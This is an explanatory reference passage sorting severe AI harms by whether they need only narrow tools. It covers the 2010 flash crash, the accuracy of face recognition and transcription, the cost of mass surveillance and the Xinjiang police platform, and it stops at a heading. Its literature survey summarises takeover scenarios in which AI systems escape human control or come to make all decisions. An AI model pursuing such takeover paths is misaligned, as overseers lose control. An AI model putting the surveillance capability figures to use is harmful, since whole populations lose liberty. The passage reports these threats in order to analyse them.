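# Which severe AI harms need only narrow, existing capabilities

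## What does it mean for a severe harm to need only narrow AI?

Most discussion of severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that can do many kinds of work, or systems that nobody has built yet. Some of the proposed harms would need such systems, but others would need only software that does one job well, such as matching faces, reading number plates or transcribing speech, and an organisation large enough to use it on millions of people. Police forces, armies and banks already run such software. A government that wants to prevent a particular harm has to know which kind of AI that harm depends on, because the developers, safety tests and laws differ between the two.

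The main international surveys of AI safety leave out single-task software. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 30 countries nominated experts, does not address risks from "narrow AI". Its successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the earlier edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, and leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, gives self-driving cars as an example of what it excludes. In a paper on international security, OpenAI also sets aside image recognition and the last stages of weapons targeting,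 while acknowledging that specialised models are already changing warfare. Each choice is reasonable, since no document can cover everything, but together they mean that some of the best-known assessments offer little to readers worried about what face-matching software could do.

### Terms

A narrow tool is an AI system that competently does one task or a small set of related tasks. An example is a car park camera that reads a number plate and lifts the barrier. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used nearly the same definition.

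A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. For example, the same large language model behind a chat assistant can draft a letter of complaint, translate a recipe and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

General agency is the ability of an AI system to choose and carry out long chains of steps towards a goal, across many domains, with little human direction. For example, an AI agent told to set up a small online shop might find a supplier, build a website and open a working payment account on its own. A system can pursue goals without being general. A self-driving car plans a route to its destination and predicts what other cars will do, but it can only drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats autonomous driving as narrow agentic AI, and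 suggests that such systems might be safe to operate if their limits keep the risk of losing control of them small enough.

The border between narrow and general is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts a model as general-purpose if it does enough distinct tasks within a single field, such as structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules. The interim report of 2024 also counted a system as general-purpose if it was derived from a general-purpose model, even if its makers had then specialised it. The definition of a narrow tool above depends on what a system does competently, not on what it was derived from. Most biology models count as narrow under that definition because they do a "small set of related tasks". Someone who drew the line elsewhere would classify those models differently, but probably not a licence-plate reader.

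Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second completes 8.64 × 10¹⁶ in a day. Several laws use training compute to identify frontier models.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers and governments use these evaluations to judge whether a model could help cause serious harm. An evaluation is like a driving test, which shows whether a candidate can handle a car but not where the candidate will drive it.

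Severe harm means mass death or injury, very large economic loss, or lasting loss of liberty or political power for a large population, whether it happens at once or builds up over time. The Covid-19 pandemic was unrelated to AI, but its deaths and economic losses were large enough to qualify. One wrongful arrest caused by a facial recognition error would not qualify, however badly it harmed the person arrested. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so some cases are unclear. Laws and AI companies mostly prefer to count deaths or dollars, but such a count would exclude a case where a population lost the power to vote out its rulers without suffering deaths or financial losses.

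### Narrow and existing are separate conditions

People often confuse the claim that a harm needs only narrow AI with the claim that it needs only existing AI. The claims differ because a harm can depend on general ability and still need no further progress in AI. An existing capability is something that AI systems available in December 2026 can do, and some of those systems are very general. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The agents on sale at the end of the year often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

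The two conditions give a grid of four cells. The grid sorts example harms by the ability each one needs, not by how likely or severe it is.

| | AI systems can do it in December 2026 | It needs further progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a narrow tool** | Roadside cameras read number plates and log the movements of most cars in a country | A drug-design program finds a recreational drug far more addictive than any known |
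| **Needs general ability** | An AI agent writes to thousands of people, keeps up a conversation with each and talks some of them out of their savings | An AI system takes over the running of a state and holds on to it against everyone who tries to remove it |

A regulator who waits for signs of future, more general AI will overlook cases like the savings fraud, and so will one who makes rules for cameras and face matchers.

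Some recent writing would call the model behind that fraud narrow. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* uses the word for anything short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do almost everything humans can. Its main example is a malicious expert using a model with powerful biological capabilities, and it also mentions the flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, as a possible case of emotional manipulation. It is right that AI can pose a great deal of danger before AGI exists. But GPT-4o could also write programs and translate contracts, and calling both it and a plate reader narrow is little help in deciding what to do about either. A language model's developer can test it for dangerous expertise before release, and its training may have used enough compute for a frontier law to apply. Such tests and laws usually don't cover a face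 matcher. This reference therefore calls the language model general-purpose and records separately that its dangerous abilities already exist.

### Earlier ways of sorting the threats

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger drew up a large table of AI disasters around 2018. The rows are levels of AI power: narrow AI, "young" AI at or somewhat above human level, and "mature" AI that has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it. The columns show whose agency causes the disaster, which may be people who blunder, people who want to kill, people who gamble for profit, an AI system in conflict with its makers, several parties in an arms race, or nobody. Because AI power grows with time, the row shows roughly how long there is to prepare. The column shows whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society as a whole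 or the AI itself. The narrow AI entries include an accident in critical infrastructure, AI in dangerous biotechnology, swarms of killer drones, ransomware that pays people to improve it, and an addictive drug. The paper also describes a worldwide "computer totalitarianism" built on surveillance, and a nuclear superpower whose secret service uses narrow AI to get more out of the forces, data and money it already has.

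Their classification has two drawbacks here. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, which leaves out a people that survives but permanently loses its liberty. Their narrow AI also includes computer viruses that chat with their victims and robots with some command of language, which an engineer in 2026 would most likely build on a general-purpose model. Their table has aged less well than their point that methods for controlling superintelligent AI would probably not carry over to narrow AI, because narrow AI depends primarily on humans.

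Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objected to arguing about a single story in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Disaster could come by any one of several paths. If three independent paths each had a 5 per cent chance (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one would come about is 14 per cent. Sotala suggested that an AI system that was not superhuman at everything would need “crucial capabilities” for a takeover, for instance in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. The scenarios vary in the advantage the AI system gains, the source of its abilities, how it comes to act freely, how strong it must be before it turns on people, and how many such systems there are. A “major” advantage is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with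 ten million deaths or more, and a “decisive” advantage is enough for world domination.

In all four of Sotala's worked examples, however, the danger comes from AI systems that escape human control or end up making the decisions. The "gradual takeover" begins with narrow systems, to which companies and governments hand over one function after another, but upgrades make some of them general before they come to make all the decisions. None of the examples involves a human organisation that uses narrow tools to do the damage itself.

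Another approach starts from the outcome. For advanced AI that is narrow and has no goals of its own, the worries fall under four questions: what makes global totalitarianism more likely; what makes war between great powers more likely; what makes misuse of AI more likely or more harmful; and what could go wrong for AI systems or digital copies of people that can suffer. This is a good list, and it brings political power back into the discussion. However, it does not separate existing tools from possible future ones, and one typical misuse worry, an artificial persona that persuades people in live conversation, now requires a general-purpose model.

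Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* has a category for failure or misuse of "intermediary (non-AGI) AI systems, resulting in catastrophe". It includes swarms of autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation, faster research into catastrophic weapons, easier access to dangerous biotechnology, and "prepotent" systems, which are not general but outdo the combined efforts of humanity in some key respects. The category does not separate narrow systems from more general ones, because it covers anything that is not AGI, including both a plate reader and a chatbot. The review lists totalitarian rule with the help of AI, for which narrow tools may matter most, under the misuse of advanced AI instead.

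In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted two hypotheses about how AI could destroy humanity or ruin its prospects beyond recovery. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and large, as when a superintelligent system turns on its makers. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems a society relies on, until a trigger the society could once have absorbed causes an unrecoverable collapse. The stages of the accumulative argument come from systems analysis. A disturbance starts somewhere, spreads through connected networks, grows through feedback, and pushes the whole system into a different state once it crosses a threshold.

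Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, manipulation has polluted public debate, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance has made citizens censor themselves, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these need end civilisation on its own. The hypothesis is a reason to take slow harms as seriously as sudden ones, which is why the definition of severe harm above includes harm that builds up. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, has since used the same distinction to argue that a well-known model of how humanity might survive AI allows for too few ways that disaster could happen.

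The speed of a harm, though, is a poor guide to the kind of AI involved. Kasirzadeh notes that the argument holds equally for AGI and for narrower systems with extreme abilities in one domain, and the 2040 storm scenario includes both hacked refrigerators and capable AI agents. A drone swarm running narrow software could kill suddenly, while a general-purpose model could weaken a labour market over twenty years.

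More recent schemes have added dimensions, but not one for how broad an AI system's abilities must be to cause a harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven other dimensions, including whether the harm is intended, whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failure, and whether people or AI systems are the source. Chin also chose three of the six risks because frontier developers already test for them, so the selection leans towards general-purpose models.

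### Four tests and three verdicts

This reference has its own set of tests, which does not appear in the literature above, and readers may reasonably weigh the tests differently. The tests apply to a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, including the actor, tools and conditions.

1. Tasks: does the harm break down into fixed tasks?
2. Planning: who does the planning, people or the AI system?
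3. Removal: would the harm still reach a severe scale if every general-purpose model disappeared?
4. Scarcity: what is in short supply, capability, labour, materials, legal permission or will?

In theory, almost any job can be split into tasks. Under the task test, a task is fixed if its kinds of input and output stay the same from day to day, so that a tool built for it keeps working. Reading a number plate is a fixed task, but persuading a suspicious official to issue a permit is not, because each sentence depends on what the official has just said.

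The planning test builds on Turchin and Denkenberger's remark about dependence on humans. If a ministry decides whom to watch, buys the cameras and sends officers to the door, people have done the planning, however good the cameras are. The hard cases are those in which people officially make the decisions but an AI system makes them in practice. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI system officially only advises a company, but its advice has always been right. Nobody will risk their position by going against it, so by this test the system does the planning.

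Asking whether a harm could still happen without general-purpose models is a thought experiment, though past events sometimes settle it. Capable general-purpose models came on the market in the early 2020s, so any severe harm that took place before then cannot have needed them. Whether a future harm would need them is a matter of judgement, and the answer is less certain where manufacturers have started building their narrow products from general models.

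What a perpetrator lacks shows how much difference AI makes, but it does not determine whether the harm needs only narrow AI. A poisoner who knows the recipe but cannot get the ingredients gains little from a cleverer model. A secret police force with a million hours of recorded calls and too few people to listen to them lacks labour, which transcription software supplies. Sometimes only the will is missing. Sotala observes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence.

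Three verdicts are possible. Narrow tools suffice if the tasks are fixed, people do the planning, and the harm would be severe even without a general-purpose model. A general model enlarges the harm if people still do the planning but the model contributes labour or knowledge that markedly worsens the harm or turns a lesser harm into a severe one. General agency is required if the AI system itself has to plan and act across many domains in a way that people with narrow tools could not match. The first two verdicts can both apply to one threat, because a general model can make an already severe harm worse. The tests can also show what kind of AI a less than severe harm needed, but that result doesn't change how severe the harm is.

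### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the event and reprints the opening of *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US stock market regulator, the SEC. The programs involved followed such simple rules that some people would not call them AI, which makes the case a useful extreme example of harm from narrow systems.

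Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and the main indices had fallen by more than 4 per cent. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of how the selling program worked. Each minute, it tried to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

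The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. These programs soon began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but bought only about 200 on balance, according to excerpts from the official report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume called for about 2,430 more sales, although hardly anyone had added to their holdings. The programs accounted for about 49 per cent of all trading during those seconds, according to FOW.

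By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The Dow Jones index had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that $1 trillion of market value had briefly vanished. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, account by account, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. This evidence suggests that the big sale in a thin market set off the crash, and that the fast programs made it worse by trading as they did every day.

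At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the contract was back almost to its level before the drop. Many shares took longer to recover, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel such trades. The cancellations affected 286 securities, according to SEC testimony later that month. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down.

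The 2010 crash clearly needed only narrow tools under these tests. Every program had a fixed task, and people did what planning there was. A fund manager decided to sell and programmers wrote the rules, but nobody intended a crash. The removal test is met because there were no general-purpose models to remove in 2010. Nothing on the scarcity list was in short supply either, since the fund had its program, its contracts and the legal right to sell them.

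Yet the harm was not severe, because most of the trillion-dollar loss was reversed within the hour. Some investors did not recover their money, since the exchanges' rule let trades stand even at, say, half the earlier price. Some of them were small investors whose automatic orders had sold for them, but their losses were far smaller than the definition requires.

A circuit breaker, a full record of every trade, and the exchanges' authority to cancel trades limited the damage. Regulators tightened the rules afterwards, but on 24 August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds still diverged from the value of the shares they held.

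## How far do recognition, tracking and transcription go towards watching a whole population?

Mass surveillance could do slower and more lasting damage than the 2010 crash, whose worst trades the exchanges were able to cancel the same evening. For most of history, a shortage of staff limited surveillance. A police force can assign a dozen officers to one suspect, but no country has enough officers to do that for every resident. Four kinds of narrow tool now do parts of that work. Face recognition matches a picture to a name, tracking joins separate sightings into a route, speech recognition turns phone calls into text, and record linkage identifies which results concern the same person.

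### From a face to a name

A face recognition program first finds the face in a picture and rotates and scales it to a standard position and size. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people. The program calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold.

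The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of these programs. *Face Recognition*, by NIST scientist Grother (2026), describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. A lower threshold finds more of the people the owner is looking for but raises more false alarms. Different algorithms also score on different scales. Grother shows two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at 6,803.72, and another from 2025 scored it at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same pictures.

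A passport gate compares one traveller's face with one document. Surveillance needs a search, which compares one face with every template in a stored gallery. A detective with a photograph can ask for the closest candidates, however weak the match, and look through them by eye. A live camera system usually raises an alert only when a match score passes a threshold.

Face searches rarely fail when the pictures are good. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary by the vendor Neurotechnology, gives NIST's March 2023 results for a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. NIST set the threshold so that only 0.3 per cent of searches for people outside the gallery returned anybody. At that setting, the best algorithm missed 0.12 per cent of the people in the gallery, or about one in 830.

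Accuracy falls a lot with worse pictures, even with a smaller gallery of 1.6 million. The best algorithms missed 0.65 per cent of faces from cheap webcams, 4.77 per cent from immigration kiosks and 5.89 per cent in profile. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen, so travellers look down, and the picture sometimes cuts off a tall person's face above the eyes. The choice of vendor matters too. Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked in the top 4 per cent of entries on mugshots but missed 24 per cent of the kiosk pictures.

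Algorithms have improved since then. In NIST's one-to-one test of March 2026, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 failed to match only 1.08 per cent of pairs of border photographs of the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Its setting wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of different people. Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They could rank the portrait first even when the search picture showed him in shadow or in full profile. They failed on a few other pictures, and a search with one of those did not return the portrait among the first 50 candidates.

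The failures that remain come mostly from very poor images, long gaps in time, injuries and children's changing faces. Covering part of the face also reduces accuracy. Apple warns that a mask raises the chance of a false match on its Face ID phone lock for twins, siblings and young children. Identical twins, about 0.7 per cent of Americans, are hard to tell apart at any threshold. When Grother compared a face only 32 by 24 pixels with a picture of somebody else, the similarity score was high, so a distant street camera can produce false matches as well as missed ones.

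### False alarms in a crowd

A live camera system makes one comparison for every face on its watchlist each time somebody walks past. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. When that rate is small, the number of false alarms to expect is

people scanned × watchlist size × false match rate.

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at about one in a million, which is low enough for a phone with one owner. A system with the same error rate that compared each passer-by with a watchlist of 18,000 people would wrongly flag about one in 56 of those not on it.

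London provides a real case to check the sum against. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every use of the force's live facial recognition cameras from 6 January to 16 October. The entries add up to about 4.65 million faces, though some people will have been counted more than once. Most of the watchlists held between 17,000 and 18,700 entries, so 18,000 is a fair round figure.

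The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested how often facial recognition produces false matches (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Volunteers mingled with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, and the laboratory later ran the video against its own watchlists. At the software's default threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 faces on the list, about one in 6,000 people who were not on the list set off an alert, or about one false match in 60 million comparisons.

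The calculation then gives about 1,400 false alarms (4.65 million × 18,000 ÷ 60 million). The force confirmed 17 false alarms among roughly 2,900 alerts.

Most of the difference probably comes from the threshold, though newer software may explain some of it. The force used a threshold of 0.64 throughout, and at that setting Mansfield found no false alerts, even against 178,000 photographs. London's 17 false alerts work out to about one per 5 billion comparisons. The table applies all three rates to a watchlist of 18,000, and its last column gives results for a hypothetical city whose cameras scan a million faces a day.

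| False match rate | Origin of the rate | False alarms in 4.65 million faces | False alarms a day in the imagined city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Apple's figure for Face ID | 83,700 | 18,000 |
| 1 in 60 million | Mansfield, threshold 0.6 | 1,400 | 300 |
| 1 in 5 billion | Metropolitan Police, threshold 0.64 | 17 | 4 |

Officers could easily check four alarms a day. But a permanent network would probably do worse than London's temporary cameras have. Police choose where to put a temporary camera and stand beside it, while many fixed cameras film from above, so faces appear small and badly lit.

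A stricter threshold also misses more wanted people. At 0.6 the system recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers who should have set off an alert, but only 83 per cent of those under 20, partly because taller people hid them from the camera. At 0.64 it would have recognised the same share or fewer. The police record can't be used to work out the miss rate, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

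False matches are more common for some groups than for others. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 when both were born in Poland, and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in London in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases can't settle the matter, but Mansfield found a significant imbalance against black people at thresholds of 0.58 or below. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that the Home Office has admitted a similar fault, at some settings, in the separate tool that searches the police national database.

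If the watchlist grew from 18,000 faces to 12 million, London's rate would produce a false match for about 0.24 per cent of strangers, close to the 0.3 per cent that NIST allowed in its mugshot test. A government that holds everybody's photograph has a further advantage, because the right person's photograph is in the gallery and usually scores higher than those of lookalikes. Existing algorithms could therefore name nearly every adult in a large city who walked past a good camera at face height, but most street cameras do not take pictures of that quality.

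### From sightings to a route

Number plates are easier to recognise than faces, because they are designed to be read and each carries a code that should belong to one vehicle. A plate reader finds the plate in an image, recognises the characters and stores them with the time and place. Phones also create records of where they have been. The network logs the mast each phone is using, which may locate the phone to within a few streets or a few kilometres, and some apps record a satellite position accurate to metres.

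Tracking software gathers every record with the same identifier, sorts them by time and can check whether the route is possible. If a plate passes one camera at 8:00 and another 60 kilometres away at 8:10, a single car would have had to average 360 kilometres an hour, so either one reading is wrong or two cars are carrying the same plate. When there is no plate, phone or clear face to match, software can try to follow a person from one camera to the next by clothes and build. This works best over short distances and can fail if the person changes coats.

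Face sightings can be linked in the same way. Suppose a person passes five cameras that fail independently, each with the 89 per cent chance of recognising a face that Mansfield measured. The chance that at least one camera recognises them is 99.998 per cent, but the chance that all five do is only 56 per cent. A network is therefore much better at finding somebody than at recording everywhere they went. In practice the failures are not independent, because a hat that hides a face from one camera can hide it from all five, so the real chance of finding a careful person is lower than 99.998 per cent.

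Combining sources fills many of the gaps. A phone record can cover the stretch between two cameras, and a plate reading can show how a car's owner left the area. But dirt or a steep angle can spoil a plate reading, a car may have several drivers, and people can leave their phones at home. Some cities are putting several of these functions on one system. Hong Kong's camera network, for example, is due to read plates and track suspects, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026).

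### From a call to searchable text

A speech recognition program cuts a recorded call into slices of a few hundredths of a second. Its encoder turns the slices into numbers that describe the sounds, and its decoder turns those numbers into words. An index then lists the calls in which each word occurs, so a search for a surname returns every call where the program recognized it.

Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 systems on the same recordings, with results up to March 2026. On English clips of up to about 30 seconds, the best system had an error rate of 5.4 per cent. Longer recordings, which include company earnings calls and interviews, are harder to transcribe. On these, the best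 commercial system had an error rate of 7.3 per cent, and Parakeet v3, which Nvidia gives away, had one of 10.7 per cent.

That is good enough for many searches. If errors fell at random, Parakeet would miss a name spoken once about 11 per cent of the time, but would miss all three mentions of a name in a call only about once in 800 times. In practice, programs do worst on unusual names, which are often what an investigator wants, and a program that gets a name wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

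Similarly, programs tend to make more mistakes with accents that were rare in their training data. An average error rate across many speakers hides this. Friends talking over each other on a bad line are also harder to transcribe than a finance director presenting results.

Transcription works well in the major European languages. The best system's average error rate in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese was 2.7 per cent, although much of that test consists of people reading aloud. Models that cover more languages tend to be less accurate. When Nvidia extended its Canary model from four languages to 25, the error rate on short English clips rose from 6.5 to 7.15 per cent. A model from Meta covers 1,676 languages, but its error rate in English is 8.1 per cent. Srivastav and colleagues test only six languages altogether, so it is much less certain how well the model would transcribe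 a phone call in a language with fewer speakers.

Several of the most accurate speech recognisers now use a large language model as their decoder, which makes them hard to classify as narrow or general. Parakeet and the model with the lowest error rate on short English clips do not use one, so mass transcription would lose little if every general-purpose model disappeared.

### The price of transcribing a country's calls

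The UK publishes the figures needed to work out what this would take. People there made 164 billion minutes of calls from mobiles and landlines in 2025, according to Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026), from the country's telecoms regulator. That is 2.73 billion hours. Srivastav and colleagues measured Parakeet v3 on long recordings at 1,000 times real time, using a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that came out in 2020. A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of processors needed is

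2.73 billion ÷ (1,000 × 8,760) ≈ 312.

The processors would have to run day and night, with calls from the daytime rush waiting in a queue. Renting them would cost about $5.5 million a year, assuming a rate of $2 an hour for each processor. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of what the UK telecoms industry earned in 2025.

The choice of program changes the result more. OpenAI's Whisper large v3 ran at 68.6 times real time in the same test, with a slightly higher error rate. It would need about 4,500 processors and $80 million a year. Transcribing the two ends of each call separately, which makes it easier to tell the speakers apart, could double either figure. Even so, the cost would be small for a government. Having people listen to the same calls would take 1.6 million listeners, each working 1,700 hours a year.

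The sum covers only the processors. It leaves out the equipment and staff needed to copy every call from the operators' networks, the legal power or secret arrangement that would make the operators cooperate, and storage. At the traditional telephone standard of 64,000 bits a second, a year of recordings would fill about 79 petabytes (79 million gigabytes). Transcripts of the same calls would take up about 150 terabytes, assuming 150 words a minute, and would fit on fewer than ten large hard drives. An agency could therefore easily keep the transcripts for decades, even if it could not afford to keep the recordings.

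Access is the bigger obstacle, because most talk has moved from the phone network to internet services. UK users spent 415 billion minutes on voice and video calls through services such as WhatsApp, Teams and Zoom in 2024, more than on mobiles and landlines together, according to TelecomLead's *Ofcom launches review on regulation of wholesale call markets* (2025). Ofcom found that 74 per cent of online adults used WhatsApp on an average day in May 2025. WhatsApp encrypts its calls from one phone to the other, so an agency that taps the line between them gets nothing that a speech recogniser can use. To hear a call, the agency would have to break into one of the phones or make the company change the app, and better transcription doesn't help with either.

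### Joining the records to one person

The tools described so far produce separate records, such as a face at a station, a number plate on a motorway and a transcript attached to a phone number. Record linkage is the process of working out which records belong to the same person. If each record carries a reliable identity number, this only requires a lookup. A country that requires an identity document to buy a SIM card has already linked most phone numbers to names.

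Without such a number, the software compares details such as name, date of birth and address, and gives more weight to agreement on rare details than on common ones. In a country of 60 million, if one person in 1,000 has a particular surname and one in 25,000 has a particular date of birth, about 2.4 people would have both by chance (60 million ÷ (1,000 × 25,000)). Two records that share both details could therefore belong to different people, but adding a postcode is nearly always enough to pick out one person.

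Removing the names from location records does little to protect people, because their movements can still identify them. A phone that is usually at one address at night and at one office during the day probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second, and few people share both a home and a workplace.

Linkage fails when names have several spellings in another alphabet, when addresses are out of date, or when a family shares a phone or a car. Even carefully kept databases contain such errors. Grother traces some of the high similarity scores between supposedly different people in NIST's 12 million mugshots to labels that wrongly list one person under two identities. A wrong link can do more damage than a wrong face match, because an officer on the street can compare a face with a photograph in seconds, while a wrong link may attach years of somebody else's journeys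 and calls to a person who never learns of it.

### What a search can answer

Together these tools make it easy to look somebody up, without needing a system that can plan. An official with a photograph of someone can find out which cameras that person passed today. The official can also use a number plate to retrace a month of driving, or a surname to list the calls in which anyone said it. In each case the official already knows whom or what to look for. Such searches used to be rare because they took so much labour, which the software now does.

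The tools are much weaker at finding people nobody suspects yet, because that depends on knowing what words and movements mean. A search for "bomb" brings up conversations about football, films and bath bombs, but misses two people who have agreed to say "cake" instead. Camera records can show that forty people entered the same house on a Thursday evening, but not whether they met for choir practice or something else.

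Someone has to read and judge the results. If a word came up once in every 100,000 minutes of British phone calls, a search for it would return about 4,500 passages a day. A large office could read that many for one word, but doing the same for a thousand words would require a general-purpose model.

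## What harm has surveillance built from these tools done?

A surveillance network produces far more leads than its software can assess, so a government that wants to act on all of them needs many officials. China's government supplied those officials in Xinjiang, a region in the north-west of the country. From late 2016, it detained Uyghurs and other Muslims there in "political education" camps. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, cites credible estimates that up to a million people were held. Police used software to help choose whom to detain, which is the best-documented link between narrow surveillance tools and severe harm.

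### How the police platform in Xinjiang worked

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform pooled records on everyone in the region and sent officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The code showed what information officials had to collect and whom they had to investigate. The researchers never logged in to the central system, so much about it remains unknown.

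The platform collected data from cameras, some with face recognition, and from checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones. Officials on home visits entered more details, down to a person's blood type and the colour of the family car. The platform linked all these details to each person's national identity number.

Many flags came from small irregularities. A petrol station, for example, recorded each car's number plate and the driver's identity card. If the driver was not the registered owner, the platform could send an officer to find out why. Using someone else's phone, staying abroad "for too long", using an unusual amount of electricity or having a relative with a new phone number could also bring a visit. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

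One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone while he was visiting Xinjiang. She sent the receipt they requested for the phone, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards. After police released another man from detention, he set off an alarm when he walked into a shopping mall, and officers told him to keep away from public places.

### One week in June 2017

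In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the China Cables, a set of leaked official documents about the camps and the platform. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), records that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

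| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training", the official name for the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not stated | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials considered almost everyone on the list fit for detention or internment. That is right if the count includes people officials could not yet detain, which brings the share to 90 per cent. If the four prefectures had sent 15,683 people to camps every week, the total would have been about 815,000 in a year, but one bulletin cannot show whether that week was typical.

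Outcomes for flagged people varied widely by prefecture. Officials in Hotan sent 92 per cent of them to camps or criminal detention, while officials in Kezhou sent 32 per cent. The prefecture totals add up to 200 more than the overall figure, but that error is too small to explain the difference between prefectures. The lists may have differed, but local officials also had some discretion, because the party committee told them to base each person's treatment on how dangerous they judged that person to be.

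When officials checked the names, they found people who had moved away, phones registered to somebody else, and dead people whose documents others were using. These problems are common when matching records, but the committee did not accept them as a reason to drop a name. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down.

Police could also target people by association without any software. Police files obtained by The Intercept (2021) describe an order to investigate an online travel group said to include relatives of prisoners. Officers in Urumqi, the regional capital, picked up one Uyghur who had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect this person, but they confiscated the person's phone.

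### Rules, machine learning and the official account

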